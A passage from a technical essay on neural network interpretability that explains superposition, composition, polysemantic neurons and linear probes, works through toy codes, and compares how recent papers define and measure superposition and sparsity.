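The six-neuron code does equally well, although it puts four colours into three dimensions. When only one colour is present, weights on A, B and C, together with the threshold, can imitate any weights on four separate colour neurons. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 on A, B and C give 2 for green, 1 for yellow, and 0 for red and blue, so a threshold of 1.5 selects green. This small amount of superposition causes no problems until two colours appear together. Red and green together turn on A, B and C, which is the pattern for yellow.

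In the dense code, a single threshold neuron with four on–off inputs can carry out 1,882 yes-or-no rules, or 2.9% of all possible rules, according to *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Mathematicians call the rules such a neuron can carry out threshold functions. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) gives 1,880, apparently because it counts the always-no and always-yes rules separately. The share falls quickly as dense codes grow. According to OEIS, two inputs allow 14 of 16 rules and three allow 104 of 256, but five allow only 94,572 of about 4.3 billion, or roughly one in 45,000.

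The five patterns with at least three neurons on form a selectable set, with all weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 2.5. A set that contains 1100 and 0011 but not 1010 or 0101 isn't selectable, because both pairs of patterns add up to 1111 and the argument about red circles and green squares applies again. Every unselectable set fails for a reason of this type. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) states the theorem that a rule is a threshold function unless a group of stimuli inside the set and an equally large group outside it, with repeats allowed, have patterns with the same sum.

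Each colour and each shape is a set of four stimuli, and these are the sets one would most like to select. Only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four patterns are selectable, so if the designer assigns patterns to stimuli at random, there is about a one in twenty chance that a single neuron could read "red". Olah writes more generally that a linear probe can't select most colours or shapes from such a code. He adds that the dense code can't represent objects in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners. With graded neurons, the point halfway between 1100 and 0011 is the same as the point halfway between 1010 and 0101, with a value of 0.5 at every neuron.

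The dense code still keeps all the information. A single threshold neuron can pick out any one stimulus. For example, a neuron with weights 1, 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5 responds only to 1101. Sixteen such neurons would turn the dense code back into a local code, and the layer after that could select any set of stimuli. The dense code saves twelve neurons in one layer, but this conversion needs sixteen in the next.

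These counts don't depend on which pattern belongs to which stimulus, but the interpretation does. Suppose the four neurons stand for "warm colour", "light colour", "straight-sided" and "stretched". Red is warm and dark, yellow warm and light, green cool and light, and blue cool and dark. A square is straight-sided and unstretched, and an ellipse is curved and stretched. All sixteen patterns are still in use, and a single neuron can still select only 1,882 sets of stimuli, but these now include every colour and every shape. The layer represents four features with four neurons, so this is composition without superposition. Telling a dense code from a compositional one therefore requires knowing which properties of the stimuli go with the patterns, as well as which patterns occur.

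### Finding "red" in a code without a red feature

Researchers often look for features by fitting a linear probe, a linear readout that predicts a chosen property from a network's activation vectors. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code by giving a weight of 1 to each of the four neurons for red objects. Yet he doesn't think the code has a red feature. This seems right, because a probe would work just as well for any of the other 65,535 sets, such as "red circle, blue rectangle or yellow square". In Garg and colleagues' terms, red is linearly accessible in this code but not linearly represented.

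A researcher can expose the difference by leaving some objects out when fitting the probe. Suppose the probe's weights all start at zero, and the researcher fits it on circles, ellipses and squares, then tests it on rectangles. In the local code, the neuron for red rectangles was never on during fitting, so its weight is still zero and the probe misses them. In the semi-local code, the "red" neuron was on for the red shapes used in fitting and is also on for red rectangles, so the probe can detect them.

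Another way is to change the activation vector and see what it then represents. In the semi-local code, subtracting the "green" direction from the pattern for a green square and adding the "red" direction gives the pattern for a red square. In the local code, adding the probe's vector to the pattern for a green square turns on all four red neurons, so the result represents a red circle, a red ellipse, a red square and a red rectangle as well as the original green square.

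Wattenberg and Viégas discuss the same gap in language models, where several studies have found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour isn't the best one for changing it. They note that a probe can easily pick up a correlation that plays no part in causing the behaviour. They also describe a subtler possibility, in which a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to each word's own vector. The new vector is t + As, where t belongs to the current word, s to the previous one, and A is a matrix. If v is the direction for toxic content, toxicity in the current word appears along v, and toxicity in the previous word appears along Av. A researcher who fits a probe only at the last word of each prompt, which might be a harmless function word, could find only Av. Subtracting Av would then leave the toxicity of current words in place, and that toxicity may matter more for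 what the model writes next. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative, but it shows how an accurate probe can still be a poor guide to what the rest of the network uses.

### The volume argument

Olah calls composition and superposition orthogonal strategies but also says they compete. Both can be true, because a code can use either strategy alone, but using both means dividing a limited number of patterns between them. The argument for on–off neurons is as follows.

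1. A layer of m neurons has 2^m different patterns. Olah writes exp(m) and calls this the available volume.
2. A readout can distinguish two combinations of features only if they produce different patterns.
3. If n features combine freely, so that any selection of them can be present, there are 2^n combinations. They all fit only if n is no greater than m.
4. If exactly one feature is present at a time, there are only n combinations, so n can be as large as 2^m.

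Between these extremes, some combinations of features occur and others don't. Each combination that never occurs frees a pattern that composition would otherwise use, and superposition can use only these free patterns.

If each of the four colours and four shapes could be present or absent independently, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and distinguishing them would take eight on–off neurons. The codes with six and four neurons work because each stimulus has exactly one colour and one shape, so only 16 of those combinations occur. If any selection of the sixteen coloured shapes could appear together, there would be 65,536 possible scenes, and no on–off code with fewer than sixteen neurons could distinguish them. The local code would then use all 65,536 of its patterns. It looks wasteful in Thorpe's examples only because one object appears at a time.

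The semi-local code can't distinguish some scenes that contain several objects, even without superposition. A red circle and a green square together turn on "red", "green", "circle" and "square", and so do a red square and a green circle. Each of the eight features can still be read perfectly from its own neuron, but the code has no feature for which colour goes with which shape. Similarly, a sum of vectors couldn't show whether the duck was on the capybara or under it. An investigator who noticed only that the two scenes had the same activation vector might wrongly blame overlapping directions.

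The weakest point of the argument is its use of bits. A graded neuron can hold more than one. Let four on–off features share a single neuron according to

h = f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃ + 8f₄.

Each of the 16 combinations gives a different whole number from 0 to 15, so four freely combining features fit into one dimension, and the code has the form h = Wf. A threshold of 7.5 recovers f₄, but no single threshold can recover f₁, which is present exactly when h is odd. Noise slightly greater than 0.5 would also make f₁ unreadable. The limit of m freely combining features does hold for graded neurons if linear readouts have to recover every feature exactly, since each readout vector must then be orthogonal to all the other features' directions. Counting patterns can't establish this limit, because it depends on the readouts being linear.

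The count also gives only a necessary condition. Even with enough patterns, the network may be unable to reach them by adding feature directions, or the next layer may be unable to use them. The dense code has a separate pattern for every stimulus, yet a single neuron can select only 3% of the sets. Olah says that retrieving items from such a code requires a nonlinearity.

He presents these ideas informally, as he might to a colleague, and warns that they may well contain mistakes. He thinks it fairly likely that neuroscientists or connectionists had already drawn the distinction, and asks readers for references. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary on the psychologist Mike Page's defence of local codes, had earlier argued that the two terms describe coding strategies poorly and that a better taxonomy might resolve some of the disputes.

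### Codes that use both

A network can use both strategies because, in practice, features rarely combine freely. Many exclude one another, as colours do in Thorpe's examples, and only a few are active on most inputs. Olah describes the combinations that don't occur as holes where the network can store other features. He notes that this is an informal version of a result in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies when one can recover a list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. He also suggests that the experiments of Elhage and colleagues on small networks explore the same trade-off, with sparsity in place of limited composition.

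Olah also counts improbable combinations as holes, which weakens the guarantee. The six-neuron code can safely use A, B and C for yellow if red and green never appear together, but if they appear together once in a thousand inputs, the network will wrongly represent yellow on those inputs. Counting patterns can't settle whether avoiding these occasional errors is worth a seventh neuron.

Superposition can help a network compose things. When Wattenberg and Viégas use r = Ax + By to record which animal is on top, every animal needs a second direction. If the animals' directions barely fit in the space before, some must now overlap. In Thorpe's terms, Wattenberg and Viégas place the result between the semi-distributed and the highly distributed code. They call the duplicate directions echo features, and expect that a sparse autoencoder would list "capybara on top" and "capybara below" as two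 separate entries. Someone counting the entries would overestimate how many concepts the network has unless they also discovered the matrices that connect the pairs.

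## What counts as superposition

The codes for coloured shapes are easy to classify because their designer lists the features and chooses the patterns. Researchers need a definition they can check to decide whether a trained network uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues give the usual one: "Superposition simply means that there are more features than dimensions." This definition covers the four-neuron code for sixteen coloured shapes but not the rotated code for "cats" and "happy".

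### What the usual definition leaves open

Only the features that a network represents count toward superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and left out the other three. This was not superposition, because the network represented no more features than the layer had dimensions.

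Elhage and colleagues also give a more formal test. They say that a layer has superposition if WᵀW, the table of dot products between every pair of feature directions, isn't invertible. Two different lists of feature values can then produce the same activation vector. But WᵀW also isn't invertible for the network that left out three features if W has a column of zeros for each of them, since their values can change without changing h. The test only works if one removes the omitted features first.

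"Dimensions" is ambiguous too. Suppose a layer has three neurons and three features, and all three feature directions lie in one plane. There are as many features as neurons, so by a simple count there is no superposition. But the directions span only two dimensions, so WᵀW isn't invertible and the layer does have superposition by the formal test.

The biggest gap concerns what it takes to represent a feature. Suppose a layer has one neuron and two on–off features, with h = f₁ + f₂. There are more features than dimensions, and each feature has a direction of length 1. But when h = 1, no readout can determine which feature is present. Training can produce such a code. Shi and colleagues describe Tom McGrath's calculation for a network with two features and one hidden dimension. If both features are important and often active, their weights can both settle near 0.71, which McGrath called the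 "confused feature" regime.

### Overlap and recovery

Prieto and colleagues deal with this gap by defining superposition for a chosen set of features, F. The set is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- **Overlap:** the direction of every feature in F has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in F.
- **Recovery:** a single readout recovers the value of every feature in F to within a chosen tolerance, ε.

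They measure recovery with the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the readout) / (variance of the feature's value)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and an R² of 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the feature's average value. The recovery condition requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

Dividing by the variance matters when features are rare. If an on-off feature has p = 0.01, a readout that always outputs "absent" is right 99% of the time. But its average squared error is 0.01, slightly more than the variance of p(1 − p) = 0.0099, so its R² is about −0.01.

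The readout can be any rule at all. Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if a linear readout meets the tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear readout does. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two independent on–off features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear readout can take ReLU(h) as the value of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as the value of f₂. It is right unless both features are active, in which case h = 0 and it reports both as absent. This happens with probability p², so for each feature

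R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

This is 0.99 at p = 0.01, 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0.5.

The best linear readout of f₁ is h/2 + p. Its R² is 0.5 however rare the features are, because making them rarer lowers the error and the variance in the same proportion. With a tolerance of 0.05 and p = 0.01, the two features are therefore in nonlinear superposition. A researcher who tried only linear probes might wrongly conclude from this R² that the layer had lost half the information about each feature.

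Shi and colleagues also give a general limit on linear readouts. If n features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the total squared error in m dimensions is at least n − m times that variance, so the features' R² values add up to at most m. With 1,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.02, at most 1,020 such features can be in linear superposition. For the number of features to go far beyond m, a layer needs nonlinear readouts or correlated features. Correlation is why Prieto and colleagues can treat even principal component analysis, a standard linear method of compressing data, as a form of superposition.

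This limit is compatible with the work of Garg and colleagues on linear accessibility, in which a linear readout can recover far more features than dimensions if few are active at once, because the two results measure error differently. Suppose a feature is present with probability p = 0.001 and a linear reading of it is typically off by 0.05. The squared error is 0.0025, which is two and a half times the feature's variance, so R² is about −1.5. But the reading is still close to 0 when the feature is absent and close to 1 when it is present, so a threshold of 0.5 tells the two cases apart. Garg and colleagues would call this feature linearly accessible, while Prieto and colleagues would say it is in nonlinear superposition, because the threshold is a nonlinear step.

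Prieto and colleagues applied their definition to networks that compress text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia, and the network had to reconstruct the list from a smaller layer. A linear readout recovered the twelve months of the year with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal, so the months were in linear superposition. Using a threshold of 0.5 in a network with 800 dimensions, they found that the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition, a total of 5.7 words per dimension.

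The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. Even the code h = f₁ + f₂ meets it, because guessing h/2 for each feature gives an R² of exactly 0.5, though that readout never shows which of the two is present. The 4,073 words therefore show that the layer carries a good deal of information about many more words than it has dimensions, but not that one could reliably read off each word.

### Borderline codes

Rotating the simplest code for "cats" and "happy" by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features but keeps the feature directions orthogonal, so the code does not meet the overlap condition. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that a definition of superposition should refer to feature directions, not neurons.

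Overlapping directions aren't enough for superposition either. In the codes h = f₁ + f₂ and h = f₁ − f₂, the feature directions overlap equally strongly, with dot products of 1 and −1. The first code fails the recovery condition at any tolerance below 0.5, no matter how rare the features are. The second meets a tolerance of 0.05 at p = 0.01 but not at p = 0.5. Whether a code has superposition in this sense therefore depends on how often the features are active as well as on their directions. Because R² is an average, a code can satisfy the definition even if recovery fails every time two particular features occur together.

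The earlier code with "cats" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8) is harder to classify. The directions overlap and a linear readout recovers both values exactly, so the pair meets both conditions for linear superposition. Yet two features could fit into two dimensions without overlapping. WᵀW has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so it is invertible, and the code isn't in superposition by Elhage and colleagues' test. Prieto and colleagues wrote their definition for layers with more features than dimensions, but F can be any subset of the features, such as their twelve months in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

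Shi and colleagues handle this case with the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by m. A packing degree above 1 means there are more recoverable features than dimensions. For h = f₁ − f₂ with rare features, the packing degree is 2 if any readout is allowed, but 0 if the readout must be linear and the tolerance is below 0.5. Low values are hard to interpret, because a layer with m orthogonal and perfectly readable features also has a packing degree of 0.

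The overlap condition sets no minimum overlap, so a dot product of 0.0001 satisfies it. Directions measured in a trained network are almost never exactly orthogonal, so nearly any set of readable features will meet this condition. From here on, superposition therefore means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which a readout can still recover the features' values.

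### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Polysemanticity is a property researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues that researchers often treat the two as the same thing. There is plenty of evidence that single neurons are hard to explain. In one experiment Chan cites, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity.

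Superposition makes some polysemanticity likely. Every nonzero feature direction involves at least one neuron, so if a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron must take part in more than one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates such a layer in which some neurons still represent a single feature. The features that share a neuron may also be related. Most people would call a neuron that takes part in December, January and February a winter neuron, not a polysemantic one. A word embedding can also have superposition, even though it has no neurons in the strict sense of Elhage and colleagues.

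Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Chan imagines a world with ten million features and a layer of 10,000 neurons that represents only ten of them. The ten directions could be orthogonal and still not line up with the neurons. Training can leave them misaligned if it ends at a good solution that isn't the best one, even though the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which might be expected to favor alignment.

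Chan trained small networks on tasks such as computing the absolute values of sparse inputs, where the best solution would give each neuron a single purpose. The networks consistently got stuck on slightly worse solutions. Much wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons still served more than one purpose. Chan considers training's failure to find the single-purpose solution one of the most likely alternatives to superposition as an explanation for such neurons.

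Neurons sometimes mix inputs because the mixture is useful for the task. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, a network can multiply two numbers by approximating the two squares and subtracting. Chan trained a small network to multiply, and it learned roughly this method. Its neurons respond to both x and y, even though it has four neurons and only two inputs to represent. Chan acknowledges that x + y and x − y could be considered the natural features here, in which case the neurons aren't polysemantic.

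Chan gives two further possibilities, both of which abandon the equation h = Wf:

- **Nonlinear representations.** If features are directions, multiplying the whole activation vector by a constant should only make every feature stronger or weaker. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) found that scaling one layer of InceptionV1 could change its answer from "cougar" to "fire screen". Chan warns that this may not carry over to modern language models, which normalise their activations differently.
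- **Memorisation without features.** A network could store arbitrary facts under binary codes whose individual digits mean nothing. The known constructions often need weights so large or so small that ordinary number formats can't hold them, so Chan doubts that training finds them.

Chan still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, and has no clear demonstration of other causes in those models.

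Lecomte and colleagues (2024) explain in more detail how polysemantic neurons can arise when there is room for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Connections are random when training begins, so two features may happen to connect most strongly to the same neuron. Training can then strengthen the overlap, for example because a penalty encourages sparse activity or the neurons are noisy. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports their mathematical result that a constant fraction of these overlaps can end in polysemantic neurons, even when there are more neurons than features.

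As a rough estimate, if each of 100 features starts out closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five collisions. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. Even with 4,950 neurons, we would still expect one collision.

Whether incidental polysemanticity counts as superposition depends on the definition. If two features use only the neuron they share, their directions lie on the same line. If one feature raises the neuron's value and the other lowers it, as in h = f₁ − f₂, a nonlinear readout can recover both as long as they are rarely active. The pair then meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions for superposition. It does not meet a definition that requires more features than dimensions, because the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

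If the features are orthogonal, some rotation of the activation vector untangles the neurons by giving each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this if there are more features than dimensions. Chan points out that much of the work on disentangled representations, a branch of machine learning that tries to separate the factors behind data, assumes only a few factors. Its methods may therefore work on rotated features but not on superposition.

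Counting polysemantic neurons can't show which case applies, partly because the counts are unreliable. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, more than 60% of these top neurons were the same for both classes in the IMDB dataset, positive and negative film reviews, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would count as polysemantic by this definition.

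*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related problem. The inputs that excite a neuron may share a word. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would seem to represent both rivers and finance. Shi and colleagues add a 2021 finding that random directions produce coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as trained neurons do.

### Mixed selectivity

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* says neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", but Shi and colleagues treat the two as different. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of task variables, such as which picture an animal sees and what it has to do with the picture. Neuroscientists claim a benefit for mixed selectivity that is nearly the opposite of the benefit of superposition.

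Two on-off variables, a and b, can be represented with one neuron each. The four possible conditions give the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which all lie in a plane. A neuron in the next layer that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of these values cannot pick out the conditions in which exactly one variable is on. If we add a third neuron that is on only when a and b are both on, the points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which no longer lie in a plane. Adding the first two values and subtracting twice the third gives 1 when exactly one variable is on and 0 otherwise.

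The mixed neuron spreads two variables over three dimensions, which lets a linear readout make more distinctions. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions, which usually makes linear readouts worse. The mixing has to be nonlinear to help. A third neuron with the value a + b would also respond to both variables, but the four points would stay in a plane.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in recordings from the prefrontal cortex. According to Shi and colleagues, the activity reached the maximum number of dimensions the task allowed after the researchers enlarged the set of neurons by resampling. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, did not reach that maximum.

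Mixing can make it harder for the brain to recover each variable separately. Orhan and Ma (2015) found in simulations that mixing could reduce accuracy more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Their variables have a value on every trial, so nothing in their model corresponds to sparse features, and the result is not good evidence against superposition. They also considered only unbiased estimators and the best linear ones, which excludes the ReLU with a negative bias that many models of superposition use to remove interference.

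### How recent papers use the word

The confusion between superposition and polysemanticity persists in recent papers. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, say that superposition occurs when "a single neuron or group of neurons simultaneously represent multiple distinct features", and equate this with polysemanticity. Any distributed code fits that description, including the rotated code. One excuse for this usage is that in physics a superposition is a state that doesn't line up with what one can observe, which Chan notes is closer to polysemanticity.

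*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) bases its definition of superposition on non-orthogonal directions, but then says that a neuron is polysemantic because the feature directions needn't match the neurons' axes. Feature directions needn't match those axes in an orthogonal code either.

Hollard and colleagues also describe nearly orthogonal vectors as a weak form of superposition. This is misleading, because small overlaps allow a layer to hold many features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension. They measure its superposition by taking each feature's largest absolute overlap with any other feature and averaging the results. For directions of length 1, this average lies between 0 and 1, and for their dataset it is only about 0.15. The measure indicates how severe the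 worst interference is likely to be, but not whether anyone can recover the features. For example, the codes h = f₁ + f₂ and h = f₁ − f₂ both score 1.

Other papers count any overlap between features as superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, say that two features with a nonzero dot product are "in superposition", although they also use the usual definition and measure features per dimension. They compared ordinary networks with mixtures of experts, which send each input to only a few of their subnetworks, and found fewer features per dimension as the number of experts grew. They call such models "more monosemantic", meaning that the models have less superposition. As they point out, every neuron can still be polysemantic when features are orthogonal, so their result doesn't show that single neurons are easier to interpret.

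*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) defines superposition as having more features than neurons, and measures it by summing the squared lengths of all feature directions and dividing by m, the number of dimensions. This gives the number of features per dimension if every represented feature has a direction of length 1, but can mislead otherwise. For example, two orthogonal directions of length 2 in a plane score 4, even though there are only as many features as dimensions. Prieto and colleagues show that the best linear compression of correlated features scores exactly 1, however many features there are.

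*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) measures superposition by the share of all features that the network represents. This works for comparing layers of the same width but can mislead when widths differ. If there are 1,000 features, a layer with 100 dimensions that represents half of them has five features per dimension, while a layer with 1,000 dimensions can represent all of them with no overlap.

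The table applies these criteria to three codes, each with two features whose directions have length 1. The rotated pair has the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The overlapping pair has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The opposite pair is h = f₁ − f₂ with p = 0.01, and the tolerance is 0.05.

| Criterion | Rotated pair | Overlapping pair | Opposite pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions (Elhage and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
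| Overlap and recovery (Prieto and colleagues) | No | Yes, linear | Yes, nonlinear |
| A neuron represents several features (Hollard and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any nonzero dot product (Chaudhari and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average largest overlap (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total squared length per dimension (Elimadi) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The opposite pair counts as superposition under all six criteria. The criteria differ most on the overlapping pair, which counts if any overlap is enough but not if there must be more features than dimensions. Making the overlapping pair's directions orthogonal would reduce superposition from 0.6 to 0 on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure but leave it unchanged on Elimadi's.

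### Two meanings of "sparsity"

"Sparsity" causes similar confusion, because some authors use it for the share of features that are zero and others for the number that aren't. Elhage and colleagues, Chaudhari and colleagues and Elimadi use it for S, or 1 − p, so higher sparsity means fewer active features. In the mathematics of sparse recovery, it often means k, so higher sparsity means more active features. Shi and colleagues, for example, write that a stronger condition on the feature directions can guarantee recovery at "larger sparsities", meaning with more features active.

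With 100 features, raising a sparsity of S = 0.8 to S = 0.9 cuts the average number of active features from 20 to 10, while raising a sparsity of k = 10 to k = 20 doubles it. So one author can write that superposition needs high sparsity and another that it breaks down at high sparsity, and both can be right. Chaudhari and colleagues add a third quantity, network sparsity, defined as the ratio of active experts to all experts. But they also say that network sparsity increases as they add experts while keeping one active, which makes that ratio smaller. Readers can avoid this confusion by converting claims about sparsity to p or k before comparing them.

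## Why superposition fails when many features are active

A feature in superposition is useful only if its value can be read from h, and every other active feature with an overlapping direction disturbs that reading. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, because features that are rarely active rarely disturb one another. This explanation doesn't specify how many active features are too many, or account for the fact that a purely linear readout gains nothing from superposition, however rare the features are.

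### Signal and interference

Suppose every feature direction has length 1, and a readout takes the dot product of h with feature i's own direction. Because h is a sum, the reading is a sum too:

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ,

where the sum runs over all features j other than i. The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Shi and colleagues write the same split for any readout vector, with a further term for whatever part of h the features don't explain.

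Suppose three other features are active with values 1, 2 and 0.5, and their overlaps with feature i are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The interference is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0, so the reading is correct by coincidence. If the second feature switches off, the interference rises to 0.2. The overlaps are the same on every input because they depend only on the directions, but the input determines which overlaps contribute to the interference.

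### How much overlap is unavoidable

Overlaps can be positive or negative, so it helps to square them before adding them up. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the squared overlaps of all pairs of different features add up to at least

n(n − m)/m,

counting each pair twice, once from each side. The proof needs only arithmetic.

1. Write wᵢ(a) for entry a of direction i. For any two dimensions a and b, let T(a, b) be the sum of wᵢ(a)wᵢ(b) over all features i.
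2. Adding (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i and j, including i = j, gives the same total as adding T(a, b)² over all a and b. Both expand into the same list of products, wᵢ(a)wⱼ(a)wᵢ(b)wⱼ(b).
3. Each direction has length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1. The m numbers T(1, 1), T(2, 2) and so on therefore add up to n.
4. If m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m, which happens when they are all equal. The remaining T(a, b)² can't be negative, so the total in step 2 is at least n²/m.
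5. The n cases with i = j contribute 1 each. Subtracting them leaves n²/m − n, which is n(n − m)/m.

Three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane reach this minimum. Each of the six ordered pairs has a dot product of −0.5, so the squared dot products add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which equals 3 × (3 − 2)/2. If two of the directions are opposite and the third is at a right angle to both, the sum is 2.

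With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to at least 99 on average. If that total is spread evenly, each overlap is about 0.03 in size. The bound doesn't depend on p or k, so making features rarer doesn't reduce the overlaps, only the number that matter on any one input. If ten other features are active, only ten of a feature's 99,999 overlaps contribute to its interference.

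A different linear readout doesn't avoid the limit either. Shortening the readout vector reduces the interference, but it reduces the signal by the same factor. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the same minimum applies to every linear readout that returns 1 when its feature has the value 1 and no other feature is active. They use the three directions at 120 degrees to show why this condition is needed. Multiplying the three readout vectors by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 cuts the largest interference from 1/2 to 1/20, but in each reading the interference is still half the signal.

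Borobia and colleagues also measured how close real and random codes come to the minimum with the best linear readout. Seven sets of random directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the minimum, and 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times. Random directions are therefore a fair test of what a large layer can do, since no arrangement has much less total overlap.

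### Two features on one line

The code h = f₁ − f₂ stores two on–off features in one dimension, and its ReLU readout is wrong only when both are active. Shi and colleagues compare this code with storing only f₁ and always treating f₂ as absent.

Dropping f₂ gives a squared error of 1 whenever f₂ is active, so the average error is p. Storing the two features in opposite directions gives an error of 1 on each feature when both are active, so the average total error is 2p². At p = 0.01, dropping f₂ gives an average error of 0.01, which is 50 times the opposite pair's 0.0002. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5, and above that, dropping a feature is better.

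The crossover at 0.5 depends on the readouts. Guessing p for the dropped feature instead of zero lowers its error to p(1 − p), which moves the crossover to p = 1/3. But then the opposite pair should have the best available guess too. When h = 0, the features are either both absent or both present, and a readout can output the probability that they are both present. The total error becomes

2p²(1 − p)² / ((1 − p)² + p²),

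which is below p(1 − p) for every p between 0 and 1 except 0.5, where the two are equal. Superposition wins again above 0.5 because absence is then the rarer state. What helps this code is that one of the two states is uncommon, and sparsity is the case in which that state is "present".

The best linear readout has an R² of 0.5, so each feature's error is half its variance, and the two errors add up to p(1 − p). This equals the error from dropping one feature and guessing its average. With a linear readout, the opposite pair is therefore no better than dropping a feature, whatever the sparsity.

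### Three features in a plane

Suppose three features lie at 120 degrees to one another and a ReLU is applied to each reading. If only one feature is active, with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero, which recovers all three values exactly.

If two features are active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The readout identifies the right two features but halves their values. If the two active values are 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the readout misses the weaker feature. A more complex readout could still recover it, as in the three-colour code with at most two colours present.

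If all three features are active with the same value, they cancel, as equal amounts of the three colours did. No readout of any kind can then distinguish this input from one with no active feature. Shi and colleagues point out that the error grows with the shared value, so it has no upper limit.

If the three on–off features are independent and each is active with probability p, exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The error is 0.5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

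| Code for three features in two dimensions | Average total error | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One opposite pair, one feature alone | 2p² | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Three directions at 120 degrees | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | 0.56 | 0.017 | 0.00015 |

The directions at 120 degrees perform better than the opposite pair when p is below 1/3, but this does not determine which arrangement a trained network reaches.

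Elhage and colleagues explain the advantage of such codes by grouping inputs by their number of active features. As p falls, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature. On those inputs, a ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference. Both small codes have zero error on these inputs, so the lowest-order term in their average error is proportional to p² instead of p.

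This explanation works only when np is small. With 100 features and p = 0.001, about 90% of inputs have no active feature, 9% have one and 0.5% have more. With 10,000 features and the same p, only about one input in 2,000 has fewer than two active features. A large layer therefore almost always has several features active at once, and its error depends on how their interference adds up.

### A hundred thousand features in a thousand dimensions

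Suppose 100,000 features have random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. On each input, k of them are active with value 1, and a feature counts as present if its readout is above 0.5.

The reading of an absent feature is the sum of its overlaps with the k active ones. A random overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its square averages 1/m because the squares of a direction's dot products with m orthogonal axes add up to 1. The sum of k such overlaps so has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution for directions whose entries are independent normal draws. Once h is fixed, the readings of the absent features are also independent normal draws, with a standard deviation equal to the length of h divided by √m.

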